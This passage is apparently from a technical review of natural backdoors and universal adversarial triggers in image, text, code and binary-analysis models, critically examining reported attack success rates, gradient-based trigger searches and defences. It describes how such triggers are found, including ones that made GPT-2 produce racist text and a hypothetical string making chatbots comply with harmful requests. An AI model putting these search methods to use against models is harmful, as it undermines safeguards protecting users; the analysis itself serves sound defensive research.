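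The order reversed in the label-specific test, where the VGG11 model with 29.51% in the universal test had an ASR of 88.40% against a single victim class and the other had 81.70%. It was difficult to find one filter that worked on every class for the first model, but at least one pair of its classes was easy to exploit.

The Class IV limit uses a trained encoder to measure the change, so it has the same weakness as using a second model in place of a human judge. If the encoder's output barely shifts under a change that people find confusing, the search will treat that change as small.

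### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Tao and colleagues found very high ASRs for the invisible type in many cases, for both universal and label-specific triggers. They describe Class IV backdoors as prevalent there too, but on some of the 20 models their search found no universal Class IV trigger. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a single filter has to change the model's prediction for a much wider variety of pictures than on CIFAR-10.

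A filter that only has to work on one victim class can be very reliable. Tao and colleagues show two natural examples, one in the VGG16 model from PyTorch's site and one in a ShuffleNetV2 model. The triggers worked on up to 98% of the victim class's pictures, and the altered pictures look much like the originals with a photographic filter applied.

The ImageNet results don't cover Class III. The closest evidence comes from targeted universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs). *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) tested UAPs limited by either L2 or L∞ norm on ImageNet-M10, a ten-class version of ImageNet. UAPs aimed at "bird" kept some of their effect when shifted horizontally or vertically. Perturbations made for a single picture did no better than chance (10%) when shifted more than eight pixels.

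These results make it likely that blend triggers would work on at least some ImageNet models, because a blended pattern is very similar to a UAP. They tell us less about stripes and reflections, which restrict the pattern more. A ten-class task is also much easier to attack than the full 1,000 classes, so these results can't replace the missing success rates.

Defences designed to find a compact patch are unlikely to stop any of these triggers. Tao and colleagues found that the masking defence PatchCleanser could not guarantee the right answer for any picture with a Class II or Class IV trigger. The overlay test STRIP also failed to protect any of the ImageNet models against Class IV triggers.

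### A trigger made of waves

For their frequency-space trigger, Tao and colleagues split each picture into regular waves with the discrete Fourier transform (DFT). For one colour channel with M rows and N columns, it is

$$h(u,v)=\sum_{p=0}^{M-1}\sum_{q=0}^{N-1}x(p,q)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{pu}{M}+\frac{qv}{N}\right)}$$

Here x(p, q) is the pixel in row p and column q, and i is the square root of −1. Each h(u, v) is a complex number that gives the strength and position of one wave. The inverse transform, DFT⁻¹, adds the waves together and recovers the picture exactly.

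The preprint gives the trigger as the patch formula applied to waves instead of pixels:

$$g(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{DFT}^{-1}\big((1-\mathbf{m})\odot\mathrm{DFT}(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{m}\odot\boldsymbol{\delta}\big)$$

The mask **m** now selects which waves to change, and **δ** gives their new values. Changing even one wave affects the whole picture, so a small patch in frequency space appears as ripples everywhere.

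The average ASR on the 20 clean CIFAR-10 models was 89.40% with a limit of 0.05 on the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm). All of these triggers targeted label 1, so the average doesn't cover other target classes.

The label-specific search was less reliable. Tao and colleagues report that it failed for two of the five pairs of victim and target class, so the ASRs they give, above 80% on ImageNet and above 90% on CIFAR-10, can't apply to every pair they tried.

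The bound of 0.05 is also hard to interpret. The inverse of the transform above divides by the number of pixels, which is 1,024 for a CIFAR-10 picture. If the bound applied to the sum of the absolute changes to all the waves, no pixel could change by more than about 0.00005, or one eightieth of a single brightness step, which is far too little to produce the visible ripples in the published example. The bound may instead apply to the average change per wave, which would let a pixel change by up to 0.05, or to the mask, which could allow a larger change.

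### Are four classes enough?

The four classes don't include every useful way to search for a natural backdoor. They came from a list of planted attacks, and Tao and colleagues also found successful triggers when they searched frequency space, the first new space they describe trying.

It is less clear that the trigger exploits a new weakness. Because the Fourier transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, the formula separates into two parts:

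$$g(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{DFT}^{-1}\big((1-\mathbf{m})\odot\mathrm{DFT}(\mathbf{x})\big)+\mathrm{DFT}^{-1}(\mathbf{m}\odot\boldsymbol{\delta})$$

If the mask and pattern are the same for every picture, the first part weakens some of the picture's own waves, much as a slight blur does. The second part adds the same pattern to every picture, as a UAP does. So the new trigger combines a simple filter with a pattern similar to the Class III triggers. If no pixel changes by more than 0.05, the trigger is also well within the 0.2 limit for blended patterns.

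A new category of trigger can therefore use a new search method but change the picture in some of the same ways as older categories. Researchers could also create almost endless new categories by choosing other ways to describe a picture and measure changes to it. To test whether the frequency-space trigger exploits a separate weakness, they could retrain a model to resist Class II and Class III triggers and check whether the frequency-space trigger still works.

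## Text models: characters, words and sentence structure

Text triggers fall into three categories, depending on whether they change characters, whole words or the structure of a sentence. Tao and colleagues illustrate all three on one line of a film review: "There is a fabric of complex ideas here, and feelings that profoundly deepen them." They searched clean models only for triggers made of inserted words, so they did not measure how common the other two categories are.

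### Characters that readers don't notice

A computer stores each character as a number. Some characters with different numbers look the same on screen, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", and others take up no space. In an example from a 2022 preprint by Tao and colleagues, the attacker replaces the first three characters of a sentence with lookalikes, and the sentence appears unchanged. According to Tao and colleagues, the BadNL attack draws on 24 zero-width characters and 31 control characters, codes that normally give instructions to a machine.

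These attacks are meant to keep the model from recognizing a word. If a Cyrillic "а" replaces the Latin "a" in "fabric", the model may treat the word as unknown. Poisoning trains the model to associate such words with the target class.

A clean model hasn't learned that association, but an attacker may be able to exploit the model in a cruder way, by replacing every letter of a review with a lookalike. Readers would see the same review, but a model that treated every word as unknown would have almost no information to use and would probably give the same answer for most reviews. This would meet the original definition of a backdoor, because people's answers wouldn't change, but not the pragmatic definition, which limits the number of changed characters. The attack also wouldn't work if the software first converted odd characters back to ordinary ones.

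### Inserted words and sentences

The simplest word triggers are rare strings, such as "cf" and "bb" in "a fabric of cf complex ideas here, and bb feelings". Other attacks add a whole sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie last weekend". The poisoned model tends to learn only part of the sentence, so a fragment can set off the backdoor. The SOS attack counters this by adding fragments to clean training examples without changing their labels.

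Words can be inserted into a text without removing any of the original, which isn't possible with pixels in a fixed-size image. An image patch can work partly by hiding the object, but an inserted word has to outweigh the rest of the review, which the model normally still receives in full.

### Synonyms, paraphrases and style

A synonym attack turns the start of the example into "There ranks a linen of complex ideas here". BadNL uses a word's rarest synonyms, and LWS learns which substitutions to make. HiddenKiller rewrites the whole sentence to fit a grammatical pattern that is rare in the training data, which produces "When they do, there is a substance of complex ideas." Style transfer changes the tone, with phrases like "the depths of the feelings thereof are deep".

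A paraphrase rewrites the whole sentence, so none of the three norms usefully measures the size of the change. A paraphrase can also lose content. In the HiddenKiller example, the original praises both the ideas and the feelings in the film, but the paraphrase leaves out the feelings. If a paraphrase drops the words that made a review positive, a model may be right to change its answer.

According to the preprint, existing search tools could find natural synonym triggers, but searching for paraphrase triggers would require training a text generator, much like searching for style triggers in images.

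### Universal triggers in 2019

Researchers had found word triggers in clean models three years before the preprint. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for short strings that produce a chosen answer when added to any input.

Their search starts with a filler such as "the the the" in front of a batch of reviews. The model looks up each word in a table and gets back a list of numbers, called an embedding. The search can calculate how to change those numbers to make the target class more likely, but the changed list usually won't match any word. It therefore chooses the available word that should reduce the loss most:

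$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{e}'\in\mathcal{V}}\;(\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e})^{\top}\nabla_{\mathbf{e}}L$$

Here **e** is the embedding of the current trigger word, 𝒱 is the set of embeddings for the whole vocabulary, and ∇L is how fast the loss L changes with each number in **e**. The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly with **e**, so its results are only approximate. The search repeats the step on new batches until the trigger stops changing.

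The table shows results for models that label film reviews as positive or negative. With only two classes, every wrong answer is the target class, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 100% minus the accuracy with the trigger.

| Trigger | Intended change | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "zoning tapping fiennes" | Positive to negative | 86.2% | 29.1% | 70.9% |
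| "comedy comedy blutarsky" | Negative to positive | 86.6% | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| "u^{b" | Positive to negative | 89.1% | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| "m&s~" | Negative to positive | 90.1% | 52.2% | 47.8% |

The two three-word triggers meet the definition of a natural backdoor because they work on most reviews of the victim class, and three stray words are unlikely to change a reader's opinion of a review. The other two triggers are single made-up words of four characters, tested on a model that builds words from their characters. They just miss the definition because they work on slightly less than half of the reviews. They suggest that character triggers could come close to working on clean models, although these two are visible and planted character triggers usually aren't.

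Longer triggers worked better. A single word reduced the first model's accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

### Words that give away the answer

Wallace and colleagues also attacked models trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The models have to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers took pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first and added "nobody" to the start of the second sentence. One model then classified 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions.

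That is a higher success rate than any of the film review triggers had, but the trigger may not meet the definition. If the first sentence says that a man is playing a guitar and the second becomes "nobody a man is playing a guitar", a reader could reasonably call the pair a contradiction. "Championship" is a better candidate, since it reduced accuracy on the same kind of pair to below 1% for all three models tested, but a reader might still take it as a claim about a championship that the first sentence doesn't mention.

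They then checked whether the trigger words had been clues in the training data. For each word and label, they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,y)=\log\frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

where p(w, y) is how often word w and label y occur together, and p(w) and p(y) are how often each occurs. The score is high if the word accompanies the label more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" had the highest score. They also tried high-scoring words for contradiction without running a search. "No", "tv" and "naked" each reduced one model's accuracy on pairs where the second sentence followed to below 4%.

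Someone could therefore find these triggers by counting words in the training data, without access to the model. Chen and colleagues describe a natural trigger as a learned shortcut, and these triggers fit that description much better than a random string would.

### How PICCOLO and DBS search for words

Tao and colleagues used two newer search tools, both designed to find planted triggers. Liu, Shen and colleagues introduced one in *PICCOLO*, and Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced the other, DBS, in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*.

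Both tools search with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. In DBS, the embedding of a trigger word is

$$\mathbf{e}=\sum_{j}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{e}_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k/\lambda)}$$

where **e**ⱼ is the embedding of word j, wⱼ is a score that the search adjusts, and αⱼ is that word's share of the mixture. For BERT, the sum has 30,522 terms.

Without further constraints, a search like this finds mixtures of word embeddings with a very low loss in both clean and poisoned models. Shen and colleagues explain that models learn only from the embeddings of real words, so their behaviour between those embeddings is largely undefined. Such mixtures don't count as natural backdoors, because nobody can type a blend of 30,000 word embeddings into a review.

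DBS avoids them with the temperature λ, which controls how evenly the words share the mixture. Suppose there are only two words, with scores of 2 and 1. The first word's share is 62% at a temperature of 2, 73% at 1, and over 99.99% at 0.1. A low temperature therefore forces the search to choose real words, but also makes the search more likely to get stuck on a poor choice.

DBS starts its search at a high temperature and halves it whenever the loss is below a set bound. If the loss is above the bound, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores. This works for planted triggers because the right words must have a very low loss, so a higher loss is a sign that the search has gone wrong. A clean model may have no trigger with such a low loss, so the same rule could make DBS abandon a natural trigger that works on most inputs but fails on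 more than a few.

### Results for 14 classifiers

Tao and colleagues ran both tools on 14 clean classifiers. They chose one target class at random for each dataset, plus one pair of victim and target classes for AG News.

| Dataset | Models | ASR with PICCOLO | ASR with DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 5 | Mostly above 80%, with at most ten words | Above 80%, with ten words |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 5 | Mostly above 80%, with at most ten words | Above 80%, with ten words |
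| AG News | 4 | Above 90%, with two to six words | Above 92%, with ten words |

The 2024 paper reports ASRs above 80% for all 14 models in one place and for "most backdoors" in another. The DBS results, which appear only in the preprint, may explain this inconsistency. Both statements can be true if the first uses the better of the two searches for each model.

Just one word had an attack success rate (ASR) of 84.78% on ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, trained on IMDB. On Rotten Tomatoes, four words were enough for ASRs above 94% on BERT and its variants DistilBERT and RoBERTa.

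The ten-word triggers are less convincing because they are longer than the planted word triggers in Tao and colleagues' examples, which have two to nine words. Ten words can also be a large share of a short review. Their Rotten Tomatoes example has 29 words before the trigger, so a ten-word trigger would make up about a quarter of the text.

All of these triggers are strings of words inserted at a fixed position. Of the nine kinds of planted text attack, they most resemble weight poisoning, which uses odd words such as "cf". The search didn't require fluent sentences, so the results are less informative about natural counterparts of other attacks in the same category, such as InsertSent and TrojanLM.

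### Tomatoes

Tao and colleagues illustrate the "tomatoes" trigger with a review praising the film as beautiful and gorgeous, where the trigger follows the phrase "it is a mood piece". They report a 90% success rate on both IMDB (25,000 test reviews) and Rotten Tomatoes (1,066).

These are the sizes of the full test sets, in which half the reviews are already negative. If the 90% includes them, as the universal ASRs for images include the target class's own pictures, the word changed the answer for only about 80% of the positive reviews:

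$$\frac{0.90-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.80$$

By the same calculation, the one-word trigger for ALBERT would have worked on about 70% of the reviews it was meant to affect, and an ASR of 80% would become 60%. The correction is smaller for universal triggers on AG News because it has four equally common classes, so 90% would become about 87%. Tao and colleagues describe the 90% for "tomatoes" as misclassifications, which would exclude reviews that were already negative, so that figure may not need correcting. Even if the correction applies to every figure, these triggers still work on most of their intended inputs.

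Another trigger, "compelling refreshing refreshing", makes the model label negative reviews as positive. Wallace and colleagues had used a list of sentiment words to exclude such triggers from their search. A reader would probably ignore three stray words of praise in front of a long complaint, so the trigger meets the definition. But the words do suggest a positive review, and the model is wrong only in giving them too much weight.

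"Tomatoes" is stranger, but it may have some relevance because people associate rotten tomatoes with bad performances, and a well-known film review site is named after them. Counting how often the word occurs in positive and negative training reviews, as Wallace and colleagues did for SNLI, would help show whether the model had learned a real association. Reporting ASRs with and without sentiment words would show how many triggers are surprising.

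### Planted triggers are still easier to find

DBS detects planted backdoors on the assumption that a search can find a trigger with a much lower loss in a poisoned model than in a clean one. Shen and colleagues tested this on models from TrojAI, a competition to detect poisoned models. A simple loss threshold correctly classified 95.4% of the sentiment models in the test set. This accuracy seems hard to reconcile with Tao and colleagues' finding of natural backdoors in all 14 classifiers they searched.

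The two results are compatible because a high ASR doesn't guarantee a low average loss. In a separate test on film review models with two kinds of planted syntactic trigger, a loss limit of 0.3 distinguished poisoned from clean models with 95% and 100% accuracy, so most of the clean models must have had a loss above 0.3. Suppose a natural trigger has an ASR of 85%, with a loss of 0.05 on the reviews where it works and 2 on the rest. Its average loss would be about 0.34, so DBS would correctly classify the model as clean.

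Natural backdoors in text models seem less effective than planted ones, although Tao and colleagues say that people can exploit both kinds equally well. The planted triggers in a sample of the TrojAI sentiment models had an ASR of 98%, compared with 80% to 95% for many natural triggers. The size of the gap is uncertain because the models and trigger lengths differ, but DBS could hardly have worked so well if clean models usually had triggers as reliable as the planted ones.

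### Triggers that sound natural

Strings like "zoning tapping fiennes" are easy to spot, so other researchers have looked for more fluent triggers. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports successful triggers that appear natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also aims for sensible phrases, tested on sentiment analysis. In this work, "natural" describes how the trigger reads, not how the weakness arose.

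A fluent trigger is more useful to an attacker who wants to avoid notice, but it may be less likely to meet the definition of a natural backdoor. Readers can dismiss "tomatoes" as a typing error, but a fluent phrase about the film becomes part of the review and may change the opinion it seems to express. If it does, the model is right to change its answer. Checking this requires asking people to label the altered reviews.

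### Models that write their own answers

The definition assumes a fixed list of classes, which question-answering and text-generating models don't have. Wallace and colleagues tried universal triggers on both.

Their question-answering models answered by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. The trigger was a string of words that included the answer the attacker wanted. On the model used to find the triggers, one string produced the answer "new york" for 46.7% of "where" questions, and another produced "donald trump" for 48.3% of "who" questions. Both triggers would narrowly miss the definition even if each chosen answer counted as a class. A shortened trigger for "why" questions succeeded 72.9% of the time on a different model, so it could qualify. Adding the chosen answer without the other words worked much less often.

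For text generation, they found a nonsensical string of six tokens that made the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early large language model, produce racist text. With the string, 63 of 100 samples contained an explicitly racist statement. It also worked on the 345-million-parameter version, which they hadn't used in the search, producing such statements in 58% of samples. The string included the name of a racial group, but the name alone produced explicit racism in only 2% of samples.

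This trigger is fixed, wasn't planted and works more than half the time, but it doesn't strictly meet the definition. Its target is a broad kind of content rather than a class, and there is no single correct continuation to measure the model's accuracy against.

The definition could apply to a chatbot if someone sorted its replies into classes, such as refusing and complying with a harmful request. A fixed string that made the chatbot comply with most harmful requests would then be a natural backdoor, provided nobody had planted it and people still recognized the requests as harmful. The GPT-2 result can't show how common such strings are in current chatbots, which are much larger and have usually also been trained to refuse harmful requests.

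## Code and binary-analysis models

A programmer can change a program's text without changing what it does, for example by renaming a variable everywhere it occurs. Chen and colleagues searched for new names that act as triggers in models that read source code, the text that programmers write. An earlier study did the same for models that read binary code, the compiled instructions that a processor runs.

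### The 44 scenarios

Chen and colleagues count each combination of model, task and target as a scenario. They fine-tuned three fairly small language models for code, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, on four tasks:

- Defect detection labels a C or C++ function as defective or sound.
- Code search ranks Python functions by how well they match a query in English.
- Code summarisation describes a Python function in English.
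- Code repair rewrites a faulty Java function.

These three models account for 36 scenarios. The other eight use StarCoder (1 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion), without fine-tuning and only for summarisation. GPT-3.5 appears only in a later test of whether triggers transfer between models.

A trigger here is a new name for a variable or function, often made of several words joined by underscores. In one example, renaming `device_id` to `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` made CodeBERT label a defective function as sound.

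The team found the names with EliBadCode, a tool for finding and removing planted backdoors in code models. It first removes tokens from the vocabulary that aren't suitable for names in the programming language. It then chooses a position for the trigger in each program and improves the trigger one token at a time, using the model's gradients to find candidate replacements.

For defect detection, the search minimises the usual loss for the target label. Code search has no labels, so it minimises

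$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,c)}\big[(1-f(q,\,c\oplus t))^2\big]$$

where q is a query containing the target word, c is a program, t is the trigger and f is the model's matching score, with 1 for a perfect match. For summarisation and repair, the search makes the target word or symbol as probable as possible in the model's output.

### Scoring

The attack success rate (ASR) counts only programs for which the model's answer changes to the target. A trigger that did nothing would therefore have an ASR of 0%, whereas such a trigger would score about 10% as a universal trigger on CIFAR-10. In summarisation and repair, an attack succeeds if the output contains the target word or symbol.

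For code search, Chen and colleagues use the average normalised rank (ANR):

$$\mathrm{ANR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\frac{\mathrm{Rank}(Q_i,s')}{|S|}$$

Here |Q| is the number of queries, |S| is the length of the results list, and Rank is the position of the altered program s′ for query Qᵢ. An ANR of 25% means the altered program is, on average, a quarter of the way down the list, so a lower ANR is better for the attacker.

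The figure is hard to interpret without knowing where the programs started. The paper describes them as initially ranked in the upper 50% of the list. If they were spread evenly over that half, the ANR would be 25% before anyone added a trigger. But the ANR rises to between 47% and 50% after a defence disables the triggers, so the programs probably started near the middle.

### Results by model and task

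| Task and measure | Intended change | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder | StarCoder | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, ASR | Label 0 to label 1 | 18.12% | 2.84% | 62.30% | – | – |
| Defect detection, ASR | Label 1 to label 0 | 57.18% | 9.94% | 73.82% | – | – |
| Code search, ANR | Higher rank for "file" | 23.59% | 24.56% | 26.45% | – | – |
| Code search, ANR | Higher rank for "data" | 30.86% | 31.56% | 26.59% | – | – |
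| Summarisation, ASR | "open" to "close" | 9.88% | 22.43% | 4.08% | 7.50% | 10.35% |
| Summarisation, ASR | "close" to "open" | 1.25% | 7.14% | 0.98% | 3.92% | 4.29% |
| Summarisation, ASR | "write" to "read" | 8.33% | 10.04% | 4.25% | 7.60% | 7.76% |
| Summarisation, ASR | "read" to "write" | 3.75% | 13.57% | 5.23% | 2.58% | 5.98% |
| Repair, ASR | `true` to `false` | 8.06% | 5.97% | 3.85% | – | – |
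| Repair, ASR | `false` to `true` | 9.07% | 3.76% | 2.46% | – | – |
| Repair, ASR | `!=` to `==` | 2.18% | 1.21% | 1.65% | – | – |
| Repair, ASR | `==` to `!=` | 4.07% | 1.50% | 1.21% | – | – |

Chen and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors are prevalent in code models, which is too strong if a backdoor has to work on most inputs. Only three of the 38 attack success rates are above 50%, all for defect detection with CodeBERT or UniXcoder. The other triggers change some answers, but most have success rates of 10% or less.

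On all three defect detectors, triggers that changed label 1 to label 0 had a higher attack success rate than those that did the reverse. In the usual labelling of this dataset, 1 means defective, so the more successful triggers hide defects, which is what an attacker would want.

The defect detectors are not very accurate. On a task with only two possible answers, CodeBERT is right 61.3% of the time, CodeT5 60.4% and UniXcoder 65.6%. They barely meet the functionality condition, and an uncertain model may change its answer after almost any renaming. Comparing the trigger with random names would show how much of the effect is specific to it, but the team reports that comparison only for search and summarisation.

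StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder have average attack success rates of 5.40% and 7.10% on summarisation, between UniXcoder's 3.6% and CodeT5's 13.3%, so their extra parameters gave no clear protection. However, both models are far smaller than the coding assistants of 2026, and the results are weak evidence about those.

### Names that mean something

Many of the triggers contain the word they are meant to make the model output. One trigger for "read" is `portion_Answer_Read_Read_READ`, and one for "file" is `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`. Programmers choose names to tell readers what the code does, so a name that repeats "read" three times is good evidence for the output "read". A person might also answer "read" after seeing that name, and the trigger would then fail the perception condition.

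Chen and colleagues don't count features that are relevant to the answer as natural backdoors. For instance, the C function `strcpy` can copy text past the end of the space reserved for it, so its presence is a legitimate sign of a possible defect. They argue that the problem is abnormal reliance on a feature, and accept that the boundary isn't always clear. The word "filename" in a search for "file" is a borderline case.

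With one trigger in StarCoder, renaming `id` to `jupyter_eid` changed a correct summary about closing an item into one about opening a project, although nothing in the new name suggests opening.

A programmer could set off some of these triggers by accident. In CodeBERT's code search, renaming `path` to `filename` moved a function containing a hard-coded secret key from sixth to second place for the query "Read credentials from file". The name `filename` occurs in 3.66% of the programs in the Python dataset. The word "Choice" from the long defect-detection trigger never occurs in the dataset for that task. A GitHub search found about 27,900 C++ results with all five of that trigger's words in the same file, but it didn't show whether anyone had joined them into one name.

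### Natural triggers against planted ones

The team also poisoned models using two existing attacks, with "rb" and "testo_init" as the planted triggers. Both attacks had success rates close to 100% on all three defect detectors, far higher than those of the natural triggers.

Chen and colleagues then compared how far each kind of trigger moved CodeBERT's internal features on 1,000 programs. In the last of its 12 layers, planted triggers moved the features by an average L2 distance of 7.82, and natural ones by 2.82. Programs with planted triggers formed separate clusters in the deeper layers, while those with natural triggers stayed mixed with clean programs. They infer that natural triggers are harder to detect from internal features.

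Part of the difference may reflect how often the triggers work. CodeBERT's natural triggers have an average ASR of 37.65%, so a sample of all triggered programs would include many whose answers never changed and whose features probably moved little. Comparing only the successful attacks would be fairer. The natural triggers were also more visible in the first seven layers, where they moved the features more than the planted ones did.

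### Transfer between models

An attacker without access to a model could look for triggers in a similar one. Chen and colleagues tested this in three ways. Two of the tests compare the small models, and these used search and summarisation.

Triggers found by searching two models usually had some effect on a third model fine-tuned on the same data, though less than on the original two. Triggers also transferred from a model fine-tuned on Python to one with the same architecture fine-tuned on Java, but less well. In a few cases, a transferred trigger worked better than the one found on the target model itself. The search had missed a better trigger for those models, so a low attack success rate in the main results may understate a model's weakness.

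To attack GPT-3.5, whose weights are not public, they trained a substitute with 350 million parameters on GPT-3.5's summaries of Java functions. The substitute scored almost as well as GPT-3.5 on two standard measures of summary quality. They searched for four summarisation triggers. One failed on the substitute, and two worked only on the substitute. The fourth, for changing "open" to "close", had an ASR of 12% on GPT-3.5. The method can therefore work against a model with hidden weights, though this attack was weak and GPT-3.5 is now old.

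### Bias in the training data

To look for a cause, the team measured how strongly each code token was associated with a target word in the training data. For each token, they took the share of its occurrences that came with the target, x, and compared it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ for the whole vocabulary:

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Tokens with z above 3 counted as biased. Every CodeBERT trigger examined for search and summarisation contained at least one biased token. Removing the biased token weakened the trigger much more than removing another token did. For example, removing "filename" from one search trigger raised the ANR from 30.99% to 40.86%, about halfway back to the middle of the list.

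But the five most biased tokens worked only slightly better as a trigger than five random ones. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that biased tokens need to appear in particular combinations. The removal test is good evidence that these tokens matter, but weaker evidence that the data are faulty, because "filename" ought to be associated with "file".

They also retrained CodeBERT for defect detection while changing seven settings one at a time, including the batch size, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The ASR of the original trigger stayed around 40%. They conclude that dataset bias is the primary cause, although in their detailed results they say only that it can be one cause. The same defect dataset produced an average ASR of 68.06% on UniXcoder and 6.39% on CodeT5, so the data alone can't explain how vulnerable a model is, unless the search did badly on CodeT5.

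### Defences

The team tried five defences. Activation Clustering (AC) and KillBadCode remove suspicious programs before training. DeCE changes the training loss to reduce the model's over-reliance on a trigger. CodePurify replaces suspicious tokens in each input. Unlearning retrains the finished model on programs that contain the triggers already found, so that it stops linking them to the target.

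| Task and model | No defence | AC | KillBadCode | DeCE | CodePurify | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect ASR, CodeBERT | 37.7% | 23.6% | 43.6% | 47.1% | 15.4% | 1.9% |
| Defect ASR, CodeT5 | 6.4% | 11.9% | 4.3% | 11.6% | 4.6% | 5.7% |
| Defect ASR, UniXcoder | 68.1% | 28.7% | 62.5% | 68.4% | 29.1% | 1.2% |
| Search ANR, CodeBERT | 27.2% | 34.3% | 33.6% | 35.7% | 37.1% | 49.3% |
| Search ANR, CodeT5 | 28.1% | 30.8% | 33.2% | 32.8% | 33.0% | 46.9% |
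| Search ANR, UniXcoder | 26.5% | 32.2% | 34.2% | 35.4% | 38.2% | 49.9% |

Unlearning worked best overall, and reduced the average ASR to 3.5% on summarisation and 1.7% on repair. Defect detection stayed about as accurate as before, while the score for ordinary code search fell by two to five points.

The test favours unlearning because it uses the same triggers that the model has learned to ignore. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger the search missed could still work almost as well as before. After retraining an image model, Tao and colleagues searched it again for new triggers, which is a harder test. The figures for AC, KillBadCode and DeCE have a different problem because these defences require training a new model. A trigger found on the old model may work less well on the new one for reasons unrelated to the defence.

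### ScanNBT and EliBadCode

Unlearning can only remove triggers that someone has found, so Chen and colleagues built ScanNBT to find more of them. EliBadCode keeps improving one trigger and tends to return several versions of it. ScanNBT saves its best trigger once the ASR hasn't improved for ten steps, then restarts from random tokens, excluding those in the triggers it has saved.

Distinct-1 measures variety as the share of tokens that are distinct, and Distinct-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. For triggers that make CodeBERT change label 1 to label 0, EliBadCode scored 0.21 on Distinct-1 and 0.41 on Distinct-2, while ScanNBT scored 0.93 and 1.00. A large gap is expected because ScanNBT can't reuse tokens from earlier triggers.

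ScanNBT's triggers worked about as well as EliBadCode's. The average ASR on defect detection was 22.03% with ScanNBT and 20.86% with EliBadCode, and the average ANR on code search was 33.21% with ScanNBT and 36.00% with EliBadCode. Both tools took about 15 minutes for each defect-detection target. A version of ScanNBT without restarts took about four minutes but found less varied triggers.

This comparison also shows how much the search results can vary. For changing label 0 to label 1, EliBadCode found a single effective trigger with an ASR of 9.26%, about half the 18.12% in the main results for the same model and target. For the opposite change, its triggers averaged 32.46%. The comparison kept only triggers within ten points of the best, so the best was at most 42.46%, compared with 57.18% in the main results. The 57.18% figure, one of the three ASRs above 50%, may therefore depend on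 a lucky search.

### Triggers in compiled programs

In *PELICAN*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) studied 15 models that analyse binary code. Security analysts use such models when they have a suspicious program but not its source code. The models may locate the program's functions, work out what kinds of data a function takes, suggest function names, identify the compiler settings, or find similar functions elsewhere.

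A trigger for these models is one or more processor instructions. Pelican, the attack tool, searches a dictionary of 119,640 instructions from real programs, so every candidate is a valid instruction. There are about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ possible sequences of three, too many to try individually, so Pelican optimises a weighted mixture of the whole dictionary, as DBS does with words, and keeps the five instructions with the largest weights as candidates.

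Adding an instruction to a program could easily break it. Pelican therefore runs a short block of the original code from random starting values and records what the block does to the processor's registers (its small internal stores) and to memory. A constraint solver then looks for a new block that includes the trigger and has the same effects. Pelican checks that the two blocks are equivalent before replacing the original.

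One example changes a single instruction. The original, `mov [rdi], rsi`, copies the value in register `rsi` to the memory address held in `rdi`. An earlier instruction set `rsi` to `rdi` plus 24, so the replacement, `mov [rsi-24], rsi`, copies the same value to the same address. The program behaves as before, but the model now misclassifies one of the function's integer inputs as a pointer (a memory address).

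The table gives the lowest and highest ASR among the models for each task.

| Task | Models | One instruction | Three instructions | Five instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disassembly (finding functions or instructions) | 3 | 91.2–99.5% | 96.4–99.6% | 98.1–99.6% |
| Function inputs and their types | 3 | 45.1–60.5% | 77.5–89.6% | 89.5–92.9% |
| Function names | 2 | 42.9–47.3% | 68.3–81.5% | 83.8–87.7% |
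| Compiler settings | 2 | 32.9–42.6% | 73.7% | 83.7–85.3% |
| Similar functions | 5 | 59.3–89.6% | 78.7–96.6% | 86.1–98.8% |

These ASRs count every correct answer that becomes wrong, but a natural backdoor has to produce a chosen answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this separately on five models that predict input types or function names. With seven instructions, the ASRs were between 86.00% and 94.35%. Random instructions reached 45.51% on one model but less than 23% on the other four, so the choice of instructions mattered.

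The changes can be large. With seven instructions, the average number of edits was 26% of the function's original length, and for StateFormer, which predicts input types, it was 82%. The two models that predict function names were also poor at their normal task. The better one was right about 34% of the time, even though an answer counted as right if more than 5% of the words were correct.

To check that the altered programs still worked, the team ran the originals' standard tests on all 1,800 of them. All passed when Pelican could change the code during compilation, and 93.3% passed when it had only the compiled program. The team attributes the failures to the tool that converted the compiled program back into editable instructions. The three disassembly models are an exception to the method because their triggers are bytes placed where the processor never reaches them.

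Zhang and colleagues also traced some triggers to compiler habits. For a given class, they compared how common a trigger instruction is inside and outside the class:

$$R_2=\frac{k_1/n_a}{k_2/(n-n_a)}$$

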